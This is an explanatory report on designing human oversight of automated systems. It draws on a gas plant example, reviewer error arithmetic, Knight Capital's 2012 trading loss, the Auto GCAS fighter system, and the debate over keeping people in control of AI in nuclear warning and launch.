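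The table applies the six steps to three actions at an imaginary gas plant where an unchecked leak would be very costly.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Time needed | What the operator could add | Default on silence | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound the evacuation alarm | Yes, at the cost of some lost work | Seconds | Two minutes | Nothing worth the delay | The alarm sounds | Any detector or person may start it, but only the shift manager may end it |
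| Close the valve to the leaking section | Yes, after a careful restart | Three minutes | Two minutes | Whether a detector test is under way, and what the camera shows | The valve closes | Any detector or operator may start it, and the operator may cancel it |
| Fill the turbine room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire | No, because the gas can kill anyone inside | Ten minutes | Five minutes | Whether everyone has left the room | No gas flows | Two people must agree to start it, but anyone may cancel it |

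The carbon dioxide default puts protecting people who might be in the room ahead of protecting the turbine. If the room is unstaffed and locked while the turbine runs, the plant's operators could reasonably choose a default that puts the turbine first.

### Who may start an action and who may only stop it

When one state of a system is clearly safer than the others, it makes sense to let any one person move the system towards it, but to require agreement to move the system away. For carbon dioxide, the safer state is no gas, so anyone may stop the release. For a reactor's emergency cooling, the safer state is usually full flow, so it should be easy to start and hard to stop.

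The American standard for reactor safety systems, IEEE 603, partly follows this pattern. It requires that operators be able to start a protective action manually. Once started, the action must run to completion, and only a deliberate step by an operator can return the system to normal. The operators at Three Mile Island reduced emergency cooling deliberately, so such a rule might not have stopped them. After the accident, American plants gave their operators explicit conditions for reducing it, including evidence that the reactor's water was safely below boiling point, which relies on a measurement unaffected by the misleading water gauge.

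Aviation regulators had to divide authority between pilots and controllers after the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed a controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made clear that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Pilots may still decline if obeying would endanger the aircraft, for example if it is close to stalling.

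When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system instructs the crew to manoeuvre, the controller has no veto and the pilot has only a narrow right to refuse. This makes sense because the two aircraft receive paired instructions, and pilots have to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds, which leaves no time for discussion. The drawback is that a controller may know about another aircraft that the system cannot detect because it has no radio transponder, and can no longer steer the crew away from it. Engineers later made the software better at reversing its instructions when one crew does not comply. A designer who allows any refusal should likewise plan how the rest of the system will respond to it.

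### How several reviewers change the errors

Two or three people often share the power to start an action, and economists have worked out how this affects errors. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. It compares a "hierarchy", in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees and works out how much agreement a committee should require.

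The same mathematics applies to alerts. Suppose each of three reviewers passes 10% of false alarms and 98% of real ones, where passing an alert means approving the action it calls for. If *x* is the share that one reviewer passes and their errors are independent, then:

- if all three must agree, they pass *x*³
- if any one is enough, they pass 1 − (1 − *x*)³
- if two of the three must agree, they pass 3*x*² − 2*x*³

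Requiring all three reviewers to approve an alert cuts the share of false alarms that get through from 10% with a single reviewer to 0.1%, but it also blocks almost 6% of real alerts. If any one reviewer can approve an alert, almost every real alert gets through, but so do 27.1% of false alarms. Requiring two of the three to approve lets through 2.8% of false alarms and 99.9% of real alerts, which is better than a single reviewer on both measures.

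These results depend on independence. Now suppose half of each reviewer's errors come from a display that all three share. For 5% of false alarms, the display convinces everybody. For the other 95%, each reviewer is separately mistaken about 5.3% of the time, which keeps their individual error rate at 10%. The chance that all three pass a false alarm is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

That is about 5%, or fifty times as many false alarms as before. The table applies the same assumption to real alerts, so the display causes half of each reviewer's 2% of misses.

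| Who must agree | False alarms passed, independent errors | Real alerts passed, independent errors | False alarms passed, half of errors shared | Real alerts passed, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 98% | 10% | 98% |
| All three | 0.1% | 94.1% | 5.0% | 96.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 99.9% | 5.8% | 99.0% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | Nearly 100% | 19.2% | 99.0% |

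Adding reviewers cannot solve this problem, because even a hundred people looking at the shared display would pass 5% of false alarms. If two reviewers had better-separated evidence, so that they shared only a tenth of each one's errors, they would pass 1.8% when both must agree. A designer with money for a third reviewer should therefore consider spending it on a second source of data. In November 1979, officers recognized the false attack because they had separate satellite and radar feeds, rather than because of their number.

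The best rule also depends on the cost of each error. In the gas plant example, an alert has a 1% chance of being real and a needless shutdown costs £200,000. The estimates below ignore any damage done while the reviewers deliberate. If a leak would cost £50 million and the reviewers' errors are independent, the expected loss per alert is about £6,100 when two of three must agree, £29,600 when all three must agree and £53,700 when any one can order the shutdown. If the leak would cost only £5 million, unanimity is best, at £3,100 against £5,600 for two of three, but with the shared display both rules cost about £11,900.

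Reviewers also take time, which adds up if they work one after another. Three people who need a minute each would use all three minutes available to the gas plant's operator. Sah and Stiglitz included the cost of evaluation when they worked out the best committee size. The arithmetic also holds only if every reviewer tries as hard as they would alone, which is doubtful if each expects the others to catch mistakes.

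### Decisions too fast for a person

No arrangement of reviewers can prevent harm that occurs before anyone can react. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight is sometimes impossible for people. They warn that poor designs can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so. People can still set limits beforehand, build an automatic stop to enforce them, and review the results afterwards.

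Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had no such stop on the system that sent its orders to the market. On 1 August 2012 the system caused the company to lose more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened.

In the days before, a technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that routed orders but missed the eighth. That server still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003. Engineers had later moved the function that signalled to this code when a customer's order had been filled, and nobody had retested the code. When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated it, and the server kept sending more orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

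Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to outgoing orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second.

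Knight's staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

People had a much better chance to help before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the first harmful trade, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC thought a second technician could have prevented the loss by checking the installation. A designer who considers only where to put a person during the trading would miss both opportunities.

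### Limits that people set and machines enforce

In November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss, the SEC adopted a rule requiring automatic limits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, are beyond reasonable limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

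Under this rule, people choose the limits and examine the results, while software stops the orders. Knight already shut down some strategies automatically when their losses became too large, but in its reviews it had not considered that the router might malfunction. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

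A designer can set a limit by multiplying the rate at which harm could build up by the time people need to respond. At Knight's average rate, five minutes of diagnosis would have added about $740 million of unwanted positions. To keep the losses survivable, a limit would therefore have had to take effect long before anyone understood the problem. An automatic stop gives staff time to investigate and decide what to do without further trades adding to the losses. However, customers' genuine orders have to wait during the stop, and the positions the firm already holds can still lose value.

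Anyone who can change a limit can override it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from the industry body that supervises American brokers, lists several ways firms weaken their limits. Some set them at unreasonable levels. Others have no adequate procedure for approving changes during the day or making sure temporary increases end. If a trader can raise the limit alone whenever the system reaches it, the limit will not stop a mistake the trader has not recognised. Any change should require a second person's approval, a stated reason and an expiry time.

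People who review a failure afterwards have to look beyond the fault that caused it. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to a list and restricted the system involved, but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The US Air Force had responded to a test data problem in 1979 in much the same way, by closing off one route through which test data could reach the live displays.

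Some errors are visible only in review. Gaube and colleagues give the example of unfair treatment of a group, which may appear only when someone examines many decisions together. A person who approves decisions one at a time could miss it, no matter how long they spent on each.

### An automatic system that the pilot can override

A fighter jet heading for the ground cannot simply stop, so the automatic response has to fly the aircraft. When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands control back. It protects pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness during a hard turn.

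Engineers first tried warning the pilot, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that warnings were not enough because they were prone to false alarms and depended on the pilot to respond correctly.

The engineers who built Auto GCAS ranked its three aims in this order: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, explains how the ranking works in practice. If the system cannot verify the sensor readings that show which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore acts if the pilot does nothing, but leaves the pilot in control if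 it lacks reliable data.

To keep the automatic pull-up from interfering with pilots, the engineers had to find out how late a pilot would naturally pull up. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. From these flights, the engineers worked out when an automatic pull-up would no longer annoy a pilot. The "nuisance budget" was their name for the time between that moment and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground. An alert pilot therefore has time to act first, and the machine takes over only near the end of the available time.

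Sources differ on how much power the pilot has over the system. Lyons and colleagues write that pilots can switch it off, and Defence Blog, a military news site, mentions an override function. But according to NLR, a Dutch aerospace research organisation, the early test team first let pilots override the system at all times, then changed its mind after extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots. These accounts are compatible if the team gave up only the guarantee that an override would always work. Limiting the override makes sense because a disoriented pilot may push the stick towards the ground with complete confidence.

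The results look very good, although most of the figures come from organisations that developed or promote the technology. *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 crashed in this way in more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. A pilot counted as saved might have recovered without help, but that is unlikely in the two cases Popular Science describes, because both pilots had lost consciousness. They came round during the automatic pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

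### Leaving the person out

Auto GCAS is the strongest case for removing human approval altogether. It performs the task better than an incapacitated pilot could, a delay of a few seconds would be fatal, and a request for approval would fail in the cases the system was built for.

The argument also applies to people who are awake. Let *e* be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong actions that a person cancels, and *w* the share of correct actions that the person cancels by mistake. Even if the person causes no delay, their power to cancel reduces the expected loss only if:

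*e* × *c* × L_false > (1 − *e*) × *w* × L_miss

A reviewer like those above cancels 90% of wrong actions and 2% of correct ones. If the loss from acting needlessly (L_false) equals the loss from failing to act (L_miss), this reviewer does more good than harm only when more than about 2.2% of the machine's actions are wrong. The threshold rises to 18% if failing to act is ten times as bad as acting needlessly, and falls to 0.2% if acting needlessly is ten times as bad. A conscientious reviewer can therefore make a good machine's results worse, especially when failing to act is the worse error.

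The reply begins with the difficulty of knowing *e*, which can be high even for an accurate detector if the event is rare. Engineers also measure *e* under particular conditions, so the value may not hold in others. Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 2003 would not, on its own, have given warning of its errors with friendly aircraft. Auto GCAS's record on fighters does not automatically carry over to other aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project notes that slower aircraft, which cannot climb as steeply, need a choice of at least three escape manoeuvres instead of one.

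Software can also repeat a mistake much faster than a person. A trader who misread a customer's order might place one bad trade, while Knight's router placed millions before anyone stopped it. So even if a person should not approve each action, somebody needs the power to stop the whole system, and an automatic limit should stop it if that person is too slow.

People may also behave differently when they trust the protection. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them might fly more aggressively. Their evidence on trust comes from interviews with 15 test pilots, so it cannot show whether ordinary pilots do this. If they do, estimates based on crashes from before the system was introduced would overstate how much protection it gives.

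Rare events leave as little data about how well a person handles them as about how well a machine does. Nobody has measured how often Patriot crews would catch a false track, and an untested reviewer is not obviously safer than an untested machine. Defenders of full automation can therefore fairly object to adding a person by default, but the two choices are not equal when the machine's wrong action would be irreversible.

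When nobody can measure the errors well, the harm from a wrong action is the best guide to which step a person should control. If Auto GCAS pulls up needlessly, the pilot loses a few seconds of flying and perhaps misses a target, so designers can accept some uncertainty about how often this will happen. A needless interceptor launch can kill a friendly crew, so leaving the person out of that decision requires either much stronger evidence that the machine is right or a limit on when it may fire, such as only at tracks that match the threat actually present.

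## Human control of nuclear warning and launch

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight, so the order to launch is the clearest case for human control. Most nuclear-armed governments say they agree. They have said much less about how many minutes a person would have to decide, or where that person's information would come from.

### The minutes available

A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from another continent, and perhaps half that or less from a submarine. Much of that time is spent on steps other than deciding whether to fire back. The table shows how the 30 minutes might be divided in a country that wants to fire its silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Apart from the 30-minute flight, the durations are round numbers for illustration, because the real ones are secret and would vary.

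| Step | Attack from another continent | Attack from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of the incoming missiles | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Satellites detect the launch and report it | −2 | −2 |
| Duty officers assess the warning | −3 | −3 |
| Staff reach the leader and explain the situation | −5 | −5 |
| Officers send and check the order, and the missiles get clear | −7 | −7 |
| Time left to decide | 13 minutes | None (2 minutes short) |

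Under this budget, a leader facing an intercontinental attack has to give the order by minute 23. If ground radars confirm the missiles at minute 12, the leader has 11 minutes to decide with two independent kinds of evidence. A submarine attack doesn't leave that much time, so launching in time would require staff to brief the leader while officers were still assessing the warning. The order might then go out before anyone had determined whether the attack was real. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

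### Launch on warning, or waiting for the explosions

The deadline at minute 23 exists only because the country in the example plans to launch on warning. A country that is prepared to wait for the first explosions can take much longer to decide, provided that some of its weapons and someone with the authority to use them survive. It also gets much better evidence of an attack, because a test tape or a faulty chip can make missiles appear on a screen but can't cause a nuclear explosion.

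The earlier rule for deciding whether to wait becomes simpler here. If explosions are treated as perfect evidence of an attack, waiting is better whenever:

*p* < L_false / (L_false + D)

Here *p* is the probability that the attack is real, L_false is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and D is the extra loss from waiting, mainly the missiles and command posts that the attack destroys. If L_false is ten times D, the country should wait unless it is more than 91% sure the attack is real, and this threshold rises to 99% if L_false is a hundred times D.

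Submarines at sea make D smaller, because they would probably survive an attack and could retaliate days later. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has no need to launch on warning. A country that relies on silos has more to lose by waiting.

D does not include the people the incoming warheads would kill, since retaliation cannot stop missiles already in flight. Defenders of launch on warning argue mainly that it deters attack, because an enemy that expects to destroy the missiles in their silos may be tempted to strike first. They can also argue that a prompt launch might destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired.

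The large nuclear powers have kept the option of launching under attack. In its 2013 guidance, the Pentagon told planners to reduce the role of such a launch but preserve the ability to carry it out. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable information about an incoming ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Neither document obliges a leader to launch. But while the option exists, staff will ask the leader within minutes of a warning whether to launch, and a leader who declines knows that the missile silos may be destroyed before anyone can ask again.

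### Perimeter and its duty officers

If a country waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first ones may kill its leaders. To prepare for this, each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union addressed the same risk with a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s.

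*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system worked. Once someone had activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

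On this account, Perimeter automated the assessment and the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person, so no missiles would be launched if no one acted. Soviet veterans have said the duty officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The officers would have had good evidence of an explosion, because three sensors that measure different effects are hard to fool at the same time. A dead communications link is much more ambiguous, because a power failure can also cause it. If a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications fault, the officers would have been the last protection against a mistaken war, and they would have known very little about what was happening above ground.

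It is uncertain how much freedom the officers had. They may have had orders to judge the situation, or only to work through a checklist once the conditions were met. The commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. If Russia has modernised it, outsiders cannot tell whether it still includes the officers' step.

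Some people who worked on Perimeter have defended it as a way to give leaders more time. A leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, confident that if the attack proved real, retaliation would follow even if he was killed. If this is right, Perimeter made it easier for the leader to refuse to launch on a warning by moving the final decision to a junior officer. It did little to deter the United States, because the Soviet government kept it secret.

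### What states have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their statements cover different steps between warning and launch. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes most of the national statements. The UN text is from General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports India's statement. The last column gives an interpretation of which steps each statement covers.

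| Who and when | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Assessment, decision, execution |
| China and the United States, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US Congress, 2024 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
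| UN General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Every step those systems carry out |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unspecified |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Assessment, decision, execution |
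| India, 19 October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Decision |

The statement by China and the United States is one of the narrowest, but it matters because the two countries are rivals. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it at a meeting, not in a treaty. The American law declares a policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle quoted in the table. The White House policy that DiNapoli quotes sets a similar rule for federal agencies.

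Russia's statement is new. In January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had made no pledge comparable to those of the other four large nuclear powers. The statement appeared in May, in a report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It mostly describes existing practice, though it also calls the approach "an immutable constant".

Kimball points out that a 2023 American draft of a declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, but that the published version left it out.

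#### The vote on resolution 80/23

The resolution "demands" human control over nuclear command systems until the total elimination of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not legally binding.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel,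 Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour (RSIS, 2026).

Several of these states had already promised something similar. But the resolution covers whole command systems as well as the launch decision, and it opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could have voted against it for either reason, so the vote is weak evidence that these governments want machines to make the launch decision.

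On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed it, but Britain and France did not. The broader resolution set up informal exchanges between states in Geneva, which Kimball calls inconclusive. Resolution 80/23 also put nuclear command and AI on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, where India made its statement.

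### What a promise about the launch decision leaves out

Critics of these promises mostly accept them but argue that AI will affect the decision long before the launch order. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the areas AI is already entering. These affect how leaders detect a threat, interpret a warning and weigh their options. The organisation asks what meaningful human control would amount to if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments or had too little time to do anything else.

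Suppose software combines satellite and radar data into one estimate, which gives a 97% chance of attack, and offers the president three responses. If the president chooses one, this satisfies the statement by China and the United States, because a person made the decision. But the president has no way to find out whether the estimate is wrong, and may never consider a better response that the software left off the list. Merging the data before anyone sees it could also hide the kind of contradiction between sensors and computer that helped American officers reject the false alarms of June 1980.

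The promises that cover "informing" a decision go further, since they require human involvement in assessment. But an officer who reads an AI summary and passes it on counts as involved, and none of the texts in the table specifies what that officer must be able to check. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) criticizes the principle for having no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account.

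The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, an online magazine, that a human in the loop will not be enough, because operators often fall victim to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, but it still predicts that AI will make war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If that is right, a ban on automated launch would prevent something governments were unlikely to do anyway and would not address the larger danger.

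### How far AI has entered by 2026

Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to integrate AI into their conventional and nuclear command systems. But Scharre and Depp, whom War on the Rocks interviewed again in 2026, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which they say is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They say work continues on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

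The most direct official evidence is congressional testimony from March 2026, quoted by Kimball. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission for analysing large streams of data. This is consistent with either account, because analysing data is part of the assessment stage, but the statement does not show that AI evaluates missile warnings or recommends nuclear responses.

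AI could also influence nuclear decisions without anyone intending it to. Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A tool bought to help officers follow a conventional war might then shape what they believe about an enemy's nuclear forces. A promise about nuclear command would not necessarily lead anyone to examine that tool. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that current US AI policy does not address how it applies to nuclear command and control.

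### Could AI reduce false alarms?

Better software might make refusal easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite, radar and other signals faster. In the illustrative time budget, cutting assessment from three minutes to one would give a leader facing an intercontinental attack 15 minutes to decide instead of 13. In the submarine case, it would remove the two-minute shortfall but still leave no time to decide.

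Leaders may not get the saved minutes. Kimball and the Nuclear Threat Initiative both expect AI to shorten the time for human judgement, because it speeds up military operations as a whole. A government could reserve the saved time for checking, or its commanders could use it to act sooner.

AI might also separate real launches from false ones more accurately. Schwartz and Horowitz list this among optimists' arguments for nuclear automation, but they add that it matters less against an enemy with a small arsenal, which produces less data to process. They also point out that there is no extensive real-world data on nuclear war from which software could learn, a problem that more computing power cannot solve. Engineers would have to train the software largely on simulations, so it might well have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one.

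The benefit also depends on how people respond to the alarms that remain. If new software eliminates 90% of serious false alarms but officers become more than ten times as likely to believe each one that remains, the total risk rises. Officers might well trust a system more after years without an error.

A sensible compromise would be to run the AI alongside the existing sensors and keep displaying each sensor's readings separately. Officers would gain another assessment and still have the evidence they need to reject it. The AI's assessment would not count as independent evidence if it came from the same satellite and radar feeds.

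### Turning the promise into rules

Proposals for putting human control into practice differ in which errors they would prevent. Kimball wants "firebreaks" in command systems to stop any action that leads to nuclear use without human approval. One firebreak would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. This would stop a software error from launching a missile directly, but the same error could still lead a president to order a launch.

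Kimball's other proposals address part of that gap. He would bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from suggesting new targets once a nuclear war had begun. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time whatever software they used. Of his proposals, this one would help most with a false warning and require the largest change in military policy.

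The Nuclear Threat Initiative instead calls for "fail-safe reviews", which are regular, comprehensive and independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants these reviews to take account of AI, which may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumption that systems behave largely as designed and can be adequately tested. A review can cover the whole chain from sensor to launch, and a government can begin one without waiting for a treaty. But a secret review gives other countries little reassurance, and the government can ignore its findings.

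Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, and argues for precaution.

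Other countries also need reason to believe a promise of human control. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify it. An inspector could count missiles but might struggle to distinguish software that waits for approval from software that does not, and the owner could change the software after the inspector left. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports to an international group of experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for cooperative agreements that turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Reports and audits could show how a state defines human control, even if they could not prove that it follows the definition in a crisis.

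These proposals are compatible, but some could begin sooner than others. A government acting alone could start a review and separate its warning software from its launch systems. Outside audits would take negotiation, and the nuclear powers have not yet held sustained talks even on what "in the loop" requires.

### The strategic case against a person who might refuse

All these proposals assume that a person's ability to refuse makes everyone safer. One argument from deterrence is that this ability can make a country weaker. A threat works only if the enemy believes it, and using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate would be close to suicidal. An enemy may therefore expect a leader to back down at the last moment, which it could not expect of a machine that launches automatically.

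Strategists compare automating nuclear launch to a move in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automation commits a country to its nuclear threat in the same way, by removing the person who might refuse to launch.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. They worry that an enemy might think it could destroy the American command before anyone ordered retaliation, because hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave less time to respond.

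#### The experiment with British MPs and citizens

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would also help an aggressor. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, AI launches automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and whether Britain should join an intervention anyway. They ran the experiment three times and registered their hypotheses in advance.

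| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
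| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, automation made people more hesitant to defy a threat. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the other threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% of participants supported intervention, depending on which version they read.

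The first study may have exaggerated the effect by stating outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later studies omitted that sentence because a real system might include an override. In those studies, the effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on credibility remained.

The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory, which predicts that automation makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable. The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. The sample was only 117 MPs, so a repeat might also give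 a different result.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarizes its findings as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first study clearly found both effects. The scenario also said that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed one of the main doubts a real government would have. In a crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that the system was on. Participants played the threatened country, so the results do not show whether any leader would be willing to give up control.

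#### Weighing the threat against the accident

Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building systems that would retaliate automatically. They warn that the software could fail or be hacked, that machine learning is especially opaque, and that a machine might act too fast for people to correct a mistake. They compare this last risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city could not recover in the same way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also calls automated retaliation highly risky and advises against it.

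The risk depends heavily on what triggers the launch. Perimeter monitored for nuclear explosions and then left the decision to a person. The system in the experiment would fire when sensors detected missiles or aircraft, before any explosion and without human approval. The kinds of false alarm that officers rejected in 1979, 1980 and 1983 could therefore trigger a launch.

A rough calculation shows how much deterrence such a system would have to provide. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once a decade and the machine correctly rejects 99% of them. It would then start a war by mistake about once in a thousand years, a 0.1% chance each year. If an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate attack, the system is worth having only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that chance is already below 0.1%, even perfect deterrence would not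 be enough. Nobody knows the true figures, but automation adds less deterrence for a country whose submarines can already retaliate after a first strike, while the danger from a false alarm stays the same.

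## Giving the person the evidence and time to disagree

A person who can stop a launch, a shutdown or a payment protects against a false alarm only if they sometimes disagree with the machine. Automation bias makes disagreement less likely in two ways. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on the Tornado. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the machine has not flagged it, as when an operator smells gas but carries on because no red light is showing.

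### Why watching a machine is hard

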